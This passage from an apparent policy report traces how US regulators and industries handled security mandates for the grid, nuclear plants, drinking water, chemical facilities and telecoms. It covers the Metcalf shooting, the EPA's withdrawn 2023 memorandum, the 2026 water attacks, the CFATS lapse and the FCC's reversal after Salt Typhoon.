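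Assante expected many small companies to have nothing critical. Wellinghoff added that the survey counted small and large generators equally, so the 29 percent didn't show what share of the country's generating capacity was involved. He still called the results a serious gap.

Some companies may have seen an opportunity to avoid costs, but Assante also offered a more innocent explanation. Engineers had spent decades designing a grid that could survive the loss of any one component (the N-1 criterion), so almost no single substation looked essential to them. But an attacker might disable many substations at once, or take control of equipment and misuse it. Assante suggested that companies treat every asset as critical until they could show otherwise.

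TSA's voluntary pipeline guidelines had the same flaw. The electricity standard was mandatory, but many companies could escape most of its duties by submitting a short or empty list of critical assets. FERC had recognised this risk in January 2008 and ordered NERC to arrange outside reviews of the lists. NERC later replaced company judgement with fixed criteria, such as a power station's generating capacity, in a version that took effect in July 2016, more than eight years after FERC's order.

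### The Metcalf shooting

In the early hours of 16 April 2013, gunmen cut fibre-optic cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, and then fired rifles at its transformers, disabling 17 and causing more than $15 million in damage. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. The attack drew little public attention until the *Wall Street Journal* described it in February 2014, and senators then pressed for action.

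On 7 March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a physical security standard. NERC drafted it, put it to a vote and filed it on time, and FERC approved it that November. Wellinghoff had written that the process typically took years, but the industry could evidently work much faster when the regulator set a deadline. The order came 11 months after the attack, which suggests that publicity mattered at least as much as the damage.

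The standard, CIP-014, requires owners of large transmission substations to identify which ones could cause widespread failure if destroyed, then assess the threats and write a security plan. The owner still makes the list. An unaffiliated expert must check it, but the owner can reject the expert's advice if it records its technical reasons. FERC had proposed letting the government add sites to a company's list but dropped the idea after objections.

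In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. FERC told NERC to study whether CIP-014 covered enough sites, and NERC concluded that it did, though it recommended clearer rules for the risk assessments. A fourth version of the standard was on the agenda for adoption at a mid-2026 board meeting (NERC, 2026). The earlier Metcalf attack had led to a new mandate even though it caused no blackout, while the Moore County attack led only to revisions of the standard that already existed.

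### Nuclear operators inspect one another

The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979 with a valve that stuck open. Operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in the same way at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant, and operators there had made a similar mistake without serious damage, but nobody had made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

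The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, responded to the accident with many new binding requirements. The utilities responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. They fund INPO, and it inspects every American nuclear power plant. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit about every two years and grade each plant. INPO reveals the grades to the industry's assembled chief executives, and the chief executive of a badly graded plant must explain the grade to peers who know exactly what it means.

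In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees judged this self-regulation a surprising success. In his account, another serious accident at any American plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them, so each company had a strong interest in how the others ran their reactors. Rees argued that INPO built a shared professional morality on that interest, and that executives felt obliged to live up to it.

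Fear might have faded with time after the accident, but other conditions helped the arrangement last. Only a few dozen companies owned reactors, so their executives could know one another. By comparison, almost 3,500 organisations ran the North American power system in 2003. Reactor owners also sold power mostly in separate territories, which made it easier to share embarrassing lessons.

Financial incentives reinforced the peer pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. Jack Devanney, an engineer who writes critically about nuclear regulation, describes the companies as each other's insurers and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer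 requires INPO membership and uses INPO's grades in setting premiums.

The last condition was a regulator that could shut plants down. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, to little effect. After the shutdown it sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the chairman and the president soon left. Devanney gives INPO much more credit than the NRC, but at Peach Bottom the institute's warnings had much effect only once the regulator had closed the plant. The NRC rarely has to use this power, but every executive who reads an INPO report knows that it exists.

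### Objections to INPO

The public cannot read INPO's grades or inspection reports. INPO's defenders argue that plant staff would stop admitting mistakes to inspectors if their words might end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Critics answer that people who live near a reactor have a right to know what inspectors found there. An activist group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for reports that INPO had given to the NRC in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, partly because disclosure would discourage companies from volunteering such information.

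A regulator may also rely too heavily on the industry's own oversight body. After Three Mile Island, the NRC commissioned research on how to judge a company's management as well as its equipment. But officials wanted quantitative proof that management affected safety, and the industry resisted inspections it considered intrusive, according to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). In the mid-1980s the commission left the matter to INPO.

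An appeals court limited that deference in 1990. Congress had told the NRC in 1982 to set requirements for training plant workers, and the commission responded with a policy statement that relied on INPO to accredit training programmes. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and the court ruled that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC issued one in 1993. Plants can comply with it by keeping their INPO accreditation, so the industry's programme survived with legal force behind it. This is an early case of codification, brought about by a lawsuit rather than an accident.

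No one can show how much INPO has improved safety. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same years. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The cavity had been growing for years, and neither the NRC's inspectors nor INPO's teams had caught it. A survey by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that the nuclear industry had learned from its accidents unevenly, especially across national borders.

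FirstEnergy owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which was idle on the day of the 2003 blackout because the NRC had ordered it to stay shut. The plant's absence did not cause the blackout, but FirstEnergy needed a regulator's consent to run its reactor while it was free to ignore NERC's rules for its power lines.

### What a company stands to lose

Before 2007, industry bodies tried to give the grid standards some force without a law. Many western utilities wrote compliance into their contracts for buying wholesale power. In the Northeast, a company that broke the rules faced increasing scrutiny from its peers and the public. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought both methods had done some good, but neither applied to FirstEnergy in Ohio.

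An industry can sometimes enforce its rules without a regulator, as the payment card companies do. After widespread fraud, they set common security requirements for merchants and payment processors. A shop that breaks the rules risks losing the ability to take cards. The card companies can make this threat because they control a service that almost every shop needs, and they have a reason to make it because fraud costs them and their banks money. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares this case, among others, with the grid standards.

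| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who can punish | What a company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid standards before 2007 | Utilities, through NERC | Mostly nobody | Its standing with other utilities |
| Grid standards since 2007 | Utilities, through NERC, with FERC's approval | NERC and FERC | Fines |
| INPO | Reactor owners | INPO, the insurer and ultimately the NRC | Reputation among peers, affordable insurance, permission to operate |
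| Payment card security | Card companies | Card companies and banks | The ability to take card payments |

Exclusion is a stronger threat than a fine of a few hundredths of a percent of revenue, but NERC cannot disconnect a utility from the grid without cutting off the utility's customers. It has to rely on fines and on the cost of the repairs it orders.

The oil industry created a weaker version of INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. It warned that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group, was the wrong organization to host one, and that oil companies were more competitive and guarded their technology more closely than nuclear utilities. In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute. Water utilities have since proposed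 a body modeled on NERC. Mitch and colleagues outline an industry-led certification scheme for AI developers, but they expect it to give companies only weak reasons to join.

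## Drinking water: a mandate without clear legal authority

EPA sets limits on contaminants in American drinking water and can penalise utilities that exceed them. It has much less power over the computers that run the pumps and dose the chemicals. In March 2023 it tried to add cyber security to inspections that states already carried out. Three states and two water associations sued, a court suspended the plan in July, and EPA withdrew it in October. Hackers have since disrupted water systems in several states, and in August 2026 senators were still introducing bills to give EPA the authority it had tried to claim.

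### Plans for the larger systems

Congress first ordered water utilities to prepare for attacks in the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, which amended the Safe Drinking Water Act. The requirement applied to community water systems (those that supply the same homes all year) serving more than 3,300 people. The America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 replaced it with a fuller one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). Each of these systems must assess its risks from natural hazards and deliberate attacks, including the security of its computers and automatic controls. It must then write an emergency plan, certify to EPA that it has done the work, and review the assessment every five years. The utility keeps the assessment rather than submitting it to EPA.

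Neither act set a security standard. Under the 2018 act, a utility that finds a pump controller open to the internet must plan for emergencies but does not have to disconnect the controller.

The 3,300-person threshold exempts 81 percent of the nearly 49,500 community water systems. The other 9,400 or so supply 93 percent of the people who rely on such systems. Congress therefore spared about 40,000 small utilities, some with only one or two operators, with little apparent loss of safety. This makes sense if attackers choose the targets that would hurt the most people, but less sense if they scan the internet for any device they can get into. The roughly 16,500 wastewater plants have no equivalent duty.

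### Oldsmar and the 2023 memorandum

On 5 February 2021 an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the cursor on his screen move by itself and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. He changed it back at once, and the water stayed safe. The county sheriff announced a computer intrusion three days later, and Oldsmar became the standard example of why water systems needed stronger rules.

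The Oldsmar incident, the best-known failure in the sector, harmed nobody and may not have been an attack. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, said that an employee had probably caused the change by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The plant's defences were poor either way, since its computers shared one password for remote access.

On 3 March 2023, the same week that the Biden administration published a cyber security strategy favouring minimum requirements, EPA sent state regulators a memorandum interpreting the rules on sanitary surveys. These are on-site inspections of a water system's equipment and how its staff operate it. States, as the main enforcers of drinking water law, usually carry them out every three to five years.

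EPA reasoned that many systems now run their equipment through computers, so an inspector who checks a chemical pump but ignores the computer controlling it has not properly checked the equipment. States therefore had to evaluate cyber security during the surveys or through an equivalent process. On this view, EPA was pointing out an existing duty, so it could skip the public notice and comment that a new regulation requires.

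The memorandum also avoided the size threshold, because sanitary surveys cover small systems as well as large ones. This made it attractive as policy but vulnerable to legal challenge.

### The case in the Eighth Circuit

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit to strike down the memorandum on 17 April, 45 days after EPA issued it. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, complained that the federal government was hurting small towns and raising their water bills, according to *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023) from the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators (ASDWA), whose members would have had to carry out the new evaluations. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), which represents utilities of all sizes, and the National Rural Water Association joined the states' side.

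The legal blog Regulatory Oversight summarised their arguments. The states said that Congress had already chosen to impose cyber security duties only on larger water systems. The associations added that Congress wanted small systems to receive help rather than regulation, because it knew they lacked the money and staff to comply. Both also argued that if the memorandum created new duties, EPA should have amended the regulation openly. The states said EPA had not even acknowledged that it was changing its policy.

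EPA needed to win on both points. A court could have agreed that a computer counts as equipment and still thrown out the memorandum because EPA had not consulted the public. EPA's reading of its own inspection rules was plausible, but the threshold was a serious obstacle. Congress had kept it in 2018, in the same provision that told utilities to examine the security of their electronic systems, and judges tend to prefer a specific provision to a general one. Lawyers at Wiley thought the case might show how far agencies could use old rules to impose new cybersecurity duties (*State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule Tees Up Legality*).

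The challengers' practical objections were of mixed quality:

- **Expertise.** State inspectors know about pipes, pumps and chemicals, and many had no training in computer security. This was the strongest objection, and TSA had run into the same problem with pipelines.
- **Cost.** Small utilities would have to pay for fixes from tight budgets. This was true, though some of the most useful fixes, such as changing a factory-set password, cost almost nothing.
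- **Disclosure.** AWWA (2023) pointed out that sanitary surveys carry public notification requirements, so a survey might tell hackers where a utility was weak. States could have limited this by exempting the findings from their public records laws, but not all of them had done so.
- **Timing.** The states argued that an inspection every few years could not keep up with new threats. That is a good reason to inspect more often, and a weak one for leaving cyber security out of the inspections that already happen.

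On 12 July the court granted the associations' request for a stay, suspending the memorandum while the case continued (ASDWA's *EPA’s Cybersecurity Approach on Pause Following Court Order*). Judges consider a challenger's chance of winning before they grant a stay, so the order was a bad sign for EPA. The agency withdrew the memorandum on 11 October, 222 days after issuing it. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, Radhika Fox, the head of its water office, cited the litigation as the reason and encouraged states to review cyber security voluntarily. The challengers dropped their suits, and the court never ruled on whether EPA's reading of the law was right.

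State regulators welcomed the withdrawal and said it left room for more flexible approaches (ASDWA's *EPA Withdraws Memorandum Requiring Cybersecurity Assessments in Sanitary Surveys*). AWWA also welcomed it, but in its press release AWWA said the sector still needed strong oversight and asked Congress for a different kind of mandate.

EPA's emergency power is narrower than the one TSA used after the Colonial attack. EPA can issue orders when contamination or a threatened attack may put people in imminent danger and local authorities have not dealt with it. That power is better suited to a crisis at a particular plant than to a permanent standard for every utility in the country.

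### Enforcing what was left

In November 2023, the month after EPA withdrew the memorandum, the sector had its first well-documented foreign attack. Hackers linked to Iran broke into control equipment at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made it display anti-Israel messages. Some of the components came from Israel, which was then at war with Hamas. Staff had to stop pumping at one station and switch to manual operation, according to GAO. Keeping the memorandum would probably not have prevented the attack, because few states could have completed a new kind of inspection by then. But EPA had just lost its only means of responding with a general requirement.

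In January 2024 hackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, a small Texas town, and security researchers later connected the group that claimed responsibility to Russian military intelligence. That October American Water, the country's largest private water company, paused billing after an intrusion into its business computers, but said its treatment plants were unaffected. Ransomware had already forced water or wastewater systems in California, New Jersey and Nevada to run manually for a time.

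EPA fell back on the 2018 act, where its authority was clear. In a 2024 enforcement alert, it said that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating the act's basic requirements on assessments and plans. It took at least 100 enforcement actions under that part of the law between 2020 and 2024.

The 70 percent figure is striking because these requirements were binding and had existed in some form since 2002. It doesn't show that 70 percent of American utilities were breaking the law, because EPA may have concentrated its inspections on utilities it already doubted. A violation could also be an incomplete document rather than a weakness hackers could exploit. But utilities certify their own assessments, so EPA cannot easily tell a careful assessment from an empty one until an inspector asks to see it.

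EPA's inspector general measured exposure more directly in 2024 by examining 1,062 drinking water systems that each served at least 50,000 people. The office found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, about 9 percent, which together supplied some 26.6 million people. Systems of this size had the most money and staff, and the 2018 act applied to all of them. The result is much better than one might expect from the enforcement figure, though this kind of outside check can miss weaknesses deeper inside a network.

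In August 2024 GAO told EPA to determine whether its legal powers were sufficient. EPA reported back that neither wastewater plants nor small drinking water systems had to assess their cyber risks, and that federal water law gave it little power to change this. Three years earlier, EPA might have hoped to close part of that gap by interpreting existing law. GAO also found that the rules EPA does enforce can work against security, because a utility with little money will spend it on meeting legal limits for clean water before funding a voluntary programme.

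### The attacks of July 2026

On 7 April 2026, with the United States and Iran at war, the EPA, the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were breaking into a type of control equipment common at water plants (EPA, 2026). The agencies updated the warning in July, days before a coordinated attack on water systems began.

More than 30 water systems in Minnesota came under attack in one week. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Officials asked residents to save water while the city drew on a storage tank, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually. Maple Plain declared a brief state of emergency. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed (McLaughlin 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities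 a new front*).

US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). As of 12 August the government had not officially blamed anyone, and neither Iran nor its best-known hacking groups had claimed responsibility for the attacks.

Estimates of the attacks' scale grew for a month. The FBI first confirmed attacks in at least seven states, and by 10 August the count had reached 12. In late August CISA announced that hackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026)). That number includes attempts that did no damage. In several cases the hackers reached the small industrial computers that control pumps and valves, changed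 their passwords and network addresses, and left utilities unable to monitor or control their own equipment (eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*). Utilities had no general duty to report such incidents to CISA, whose national reporting rule was still unfinished, so officials had to rely on whatever states and utilities told them.

The methods were simple. Many of the devices were connected directly to the internet, and some still had their default usernames and passwords. Michael Garcia, a former CISA policy official, said in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) that experts had known about the necessary precautions for decades. No one reported a major problem with water safety.

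The July attacks were better evidence of a gap than Oldsmar had been. Several federal agencies had identified the threat months earlier and told utilities how to protect themselves, but many had not done so. Some may never have seen the warning. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, has about 400 members, while the country has roughly 150,000 water and wastewater systems.

Some small utilities were careful about security. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association said he had deliberately kept remote-access technology out of his plant because maintaining it securely would take too much time, money and expertise. For a town with one or two operators, disconnecting the equipment may be a better defence than any plan.

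### Money, standards and who writes them

On 10 August Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar, both Democrats, introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act. It would give EPA clear authority to assess cyber threats across drinking water and wastewater, order utilities to fix the weaknesses it found, and require evaluations at large utilities. This would settle the question the Eighth Circuit left open. A spokesperson for Schiff said he might try to attach it to a larger bill before the end of the year but had not chosen one.

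Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for water, called the attacks frightening but said utilities needed more resources. She argued that they lacked the capacity to deal with cyber threats and did not even know what help to request. EPA's inspection results partly support her, since a legal duty to write a plan evidently did not enable utilities to write a good one. Lawmakers have avoided imposing new rules on the smallest systems for most of two decades, and a House bill to add specific standards to the 2002 law failed in 2009 and 2010.

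The Senate's water resources bill for 2026 follows Capito's approach. It would fund cyber security training, create grants for wastewater plants and help utilities join WaterISAC. But Congress has a poor record of funding such programmes. It authorised cyber security assistance for water utilities in 2018 and grants for advanced technology in 2021 but, according to the Congressional Research Service, specified no money for either. A separate grant programme for larger systems has received funding since 2023. Most water utilities have had neither the subsidy that Chung proposed nor a security standard.

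The executive branch has been cutting its own help to water utilities. GAO reported in May 2026 that EPA's strategy for the sector still depended on voluntary partnership with CISA and the utilities, but the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the part of CISA that works with infrastructure owners by about 65 percent. In April 2024, President Biden told agencies to establish minimum security requirements for critical infrastructure. President Trump ordered a review of that policy in March 2025, to be finished within 180 days, but his administration had published no changes by May 2026.

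Volunteers have provided some of the missing support. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, helped launch the Water Watch Center in August 2026 to give small utilities expert help. By late November, more than 100 systems had contacted it and utilities in 26 states had signed up, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). That is quick growth for a new organisation, but the total is still well under 1 percent of the sector. Braun wants the federal government to take over the funding because philanthropy cannot pay for it indefinitely.

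Much of the water industry wants binding standards, provided the industry helps write them. AWWA endorsed this approach in October 2021, well before it went to court against EPA. The Water Risk and Resilience Organization Establishment Act would create an independent, nongovernmental body to develop minimum cyber security requirements, with EPA overseeing it much as FERC oversees NERC. After the July attacks, NAWC (2026), the association of private water companies, urged Congress to pass the act. NAWC said that more than 90 percent of its members had comprehensive cyber security plans, while many other utilities lacked even basic protections. A common standard would therefore cost NAWC's members relatively little.

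The lawsuit was thus partly about who should control the rules. An industry body would answer the objection about expertise better than state inspectors could, and it might keep sensitive findings out of public files. But the Congressional Research Service notes that any organisation holding utilities' assessments would become a target for hackers.

Water utilities also lack the shared network that gives power companies a reason to police one another. Most water systems are not connected, so a failure in Braham does not cut off the next town. The July attacks showed that utilities share a weakness, because they buy similar controllers and leave them similarly exposed. But a well-run utility gains little from its neighbour's good passwords, and may be less willing than an electricity company to pay for a body to check them.

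States can regulate water utilities without waiting for Congress, since they do not depend on EPA's powers. A 2017 New Jersey law requires larger water suppliers with internet-connected controls to run cyber security programmes, and in 2021 the state added a duty to report incidents. In July 2025 New York proposed cyber security rules for systems serving more than 3,300 people, the threshold Congress uses, with further duties for the largest. New Jersey was still among the states with outages in July 2026. The affected utilities may have been too small for the state's law to cover, or they may have had the required programme but left a device exposed.

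## Chemicals and telecoms: binding rules that ended

Two American security mandates ended, and the government went back to asking for voluntary cooperation. They are counterexamples to the fourth premise of the common argument, that a mandate lasts once government has imposed it. Operators of high-risk chemical plants had to meet federal security standards for 16 years, until Congress let the underlying law expire in July 2023. Telephone and internet carriers had a binding duty to secure their networks for ten months in 2025, until the agency that had announced the duty withdrew it.

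### Responsible Care

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The American public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent, and no company could repair the industry's reputation alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most US chemicals, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

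Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no results for them to reach, so a company could meet its duty to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. A decade later, one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

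*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this had made members cleaner. It used the government's register of toxic emissions, which covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996.

1. **Weight the emissions by toxicity.** They divided each chemical's emissions by the size of spill that a company must report to the authorities. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit.
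2. **Predict each plant's emissions.** For every branch of the industry in every year, they fitted a curve, E* = α + β₁s + β₂s², where s is the number of employees and E* the emissions to expect from a plant of that size.
3. **Score the plant.** The score was the gap between actual and expected emissions, so a positive number meant a plant dirtier than its peers. A firm's score was the average across its plants, weighted by size.
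4. **Compare improvement.** They checked whether members' scores fell faster from year to year than those of other firms, allowing for size, starting emissions and how well known the company was. For the last of these they asked business students which names they recognised.

In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter test, which compared each firm with itself over time, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depended on firms joining or leaving, and few did in those years, so King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme had done harm. They were more confident that it had not helped. Total toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members cut theirs no faster after 1990 than before.

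Companies that were dirty for their size were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that some joined for cover, since an outsider could not tell a member that had changed its plants from one that had only signed the codes. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study's statistical models explained only a small part of the differences between firms.

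The study measured pollution, so it is only indirect evidence about security, but it helps explain why INPO, the nuclear industry's institute, got better results from a similar idea. INPO inspected plants itself, and King and Lenox point out that it twice passed its findings to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Responsible Care had no inspectors and no regulator behind it.

### From an industry code to federal standards

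The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, tightened the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Asked about the study in October 2002, a Responsible Care spokesman said a new mandatory security programme with outside verification was already in place (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). According to a government report King later cited, the research directly helped improve Responsible Care (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*).

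The new security code addressed the complaint about self-assessment, but it bound only the association's members. Members owned about a third of the industry's plants in King and Lenox's data, so a terrorist looking for chlorine could still target a plant the code didn't cover.

Congress passed a chemical security law in 2006, and DHS used it to set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. Companies that held listed chemicals above certain amounts had to report them. The department ranked the sites, mainly by the quantity and concentration of dangerous material they held, and by 2023 it had classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 (7 percent) as high-risk. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, including those for fencing, access and cyber security. Inspectors were to visit every two years, and the agency could order a company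 to correct what it had neglected. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, describes how the programme worked and what has happened since it ended.

One of the 18 standards dealt with terrorist links among staff and visitors. Only the government can check names against its terrorist watchlist, so CISA did this for the companies starting in 2015. By 2023 it was continuously checking about 500,000 people, at a cost of about $500,000 a year, and had found some who were on the list.

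CFATS also had gaps. In 2014 GAO found that more than 1,300 sites had reported holding ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used as an explosive, while state records showed other sites that held it but had not reported. Anderson (2019), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that some of those sites had no duty to report and some may have ignored it. DHS said that sites had increased their security measures by almost 60 percent under the programme, but that figure counts precautions and cannot be converted into attacks prevented. GAO also found that the department did not measure how much its inspections reduced a plant's vulnerability (HSToday's *DHS should take actions to measure reduction in chemical facility vulnerability*).

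### How the chemical standards lapsed

The 2006 law gave DHS its authority for only three years. Congress renewed it every few years after that, even though the first Trump administration proposed abolishing the programme in 2020. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another two years. With the summer recess so close, supporters in the Senate needed every senator's consent to bring up the House bill, and Senator Rand Paul objected on 26 July. The authority expired on 28 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

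The regulated companies had wanted the standards to continue. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* reported that the American Chemistry Council and the association of specialty chemical makers both urged senators to renew them. A CISA column in HSToday later argued that people easily underestimate a regulatory programme that works without controversy. That probably explains part of the lapse. A bill that almost everyone supports can still go without a vote when the calendar is crowded, because few voters will punish a senator for neglecting it.

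CISA cancelled its inspections, which had been running at about 160 a month, and moved roughly 100 inspectors to ChemLock, a voluntary programme it had started as a pilot in 2021. ChemLock offers companies free site assessments, training and exercises. If a company declines the advice, the agency can do nothing (Quartz's *The US government is eager to restore powers*). At 160 a month, CISA would have carried out about 6,000 more inspections by September 2026.

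The voluntary programme then shrank too. In its 2026 budget, the administration proposed cutting 178 chemical security posts and eliminating ChemLock, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows the programme. ChemLock still existed in September 2026, but CISA had limited its on-site services. The number of people working on chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025. Companies told GAO that they heard less from CISA about weaknesses and had lost longtime contacts.

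Congress had not restored CFATS by September 2026, more than three years after it lapsed. By then, GAO was recommending a much smaller step, that CISA find a way for companies to have their staff checked against the watchlist voluntarily and seek new legal powers if it needed them. CISA rejected the recommendation. Its officials had warned that they could not predict how many companies would sign up and that the checks would mean handling a lot of personal data, though they also called the absence of the checks a significant risk.

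Nobody knows how much security the plants have given up. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects of losing the programme, and it can no longer collect the data it would need. Many large companies have probably kept the fences and cameras they already paid for. The plants that did the least under inspection are the most likely to have reduced their security, and they have little reason to report it.

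### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 it emerged that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telecoms companies. The group breached at least nine, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. The hackers got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the national telecoms networks. CISA kept it from the public for four years, until the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained it through a lawsuit. Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and so prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*).

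Wyden's claim is doubtful for two reasons. First, one weakness the report described was SS7, an old signalling system that connects phone networks, but two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not used it to get in. One of them said the hackers had used it only for some early reconnaissance. Second, Congress might not have acted in time. After the 2003 blackout, it needed almost two years to pass a grid law that most people already supported. It would have had a little over two years to regulate the phone companies on the basis of a report, and the companies would then have needed time to comply.

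### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, responded on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president. It relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law that requires carriers to build their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps. Section 105 requires carriers to ensure that any interception "within its switching premises" happens only with lawful authority. The commission reasoned that carriers cannot ensure this if hackers can get in, so the law already required them to secure their networks.

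The ruling took effect immediately. Under it, carriers were unlikely to comply without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, limiting who can access which systems, and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Failing to fix known flaws would also appear to fall short. A regulation proposed alongside the ruling would have required a much wider group, from television stations to satellite operators, to write and follow security plans.

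In February 2025, three carrier associations asked the commission to withdraw the ruling. In October they sent a letter listing what carriers had done since the hacks. On 20 November, with Brendan Carr now its chairman, the commission voted 2 to 1 to rescind the ruling and drop the proposed regulation. The majority set out its reasons in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

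Its legal case had three parts. First, the FCC can enforce CALEA only through regulations, but it had issued the January ruling as an interpretation, without asking for public comment. Second, Section 105 covers a carrier's switching premises, but the ruling covered its whole network. Third, to "intercept" a communication means to capture it as it travels, but many of the precautions also protect stored data.

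On policy, the majority objected that the ruling placed the same vague duty on every carrier, whatever its size or risk, and did not identify which weaknesses to fix first. It preferred cooperation. Carriers had agreed to fix flaws faster, review who had access to their systems, search more actively for intruders and share more information with one another and the government.

Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, calling the January decisions the agency's only meaningful response to the attack and writing that "handshake agreements without teeth will not stop state-sponsored hackers" (Gomez 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*). She argued that after the next breach, nobody would have a standard for judging what a carrier should have done. The majority had listed security requirements that carriers already faced under securities and state law. She took the list as an admission that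 rules are sometimes necessary, and noted that those rules had not dealt with the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used.

The majority had the stronger legal argument, at least about the ruling itself. Gomez quotes Section 105 to support her position, but her quotation includes the words "within its switching premises", and she does not explain how they cover a whole network. She had a good answer on procedure, however, because she had proposed a bipartisan rulemaking with public comment, which would have resolved the complaint about haste and let the commission be more precise. The majority declined, so its legal objections better explain why it withdrew the ruling than why it did not replace it.

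The policy argument is weaker. The majority's own order records that the hackers used known, avoidable flaws, and the January ruling had called for fixing known flaws, among other measures. The evidence that cooperation was working came mostly from the carriers' associations, whose letter described steps that providers had taken "where practical and commensurate with the risk". The order sets no deadlines for these steps and provides no means of checking them.

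The commission still imposed security rules in other areas. In June 2026 it ordered participants in the national emergency alert systems, including television stations that relay alerts, to use strong passwords and firewalls and to update software promptly, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026). Seven months earlier, it had lifted a similar password requirement for phone companies.

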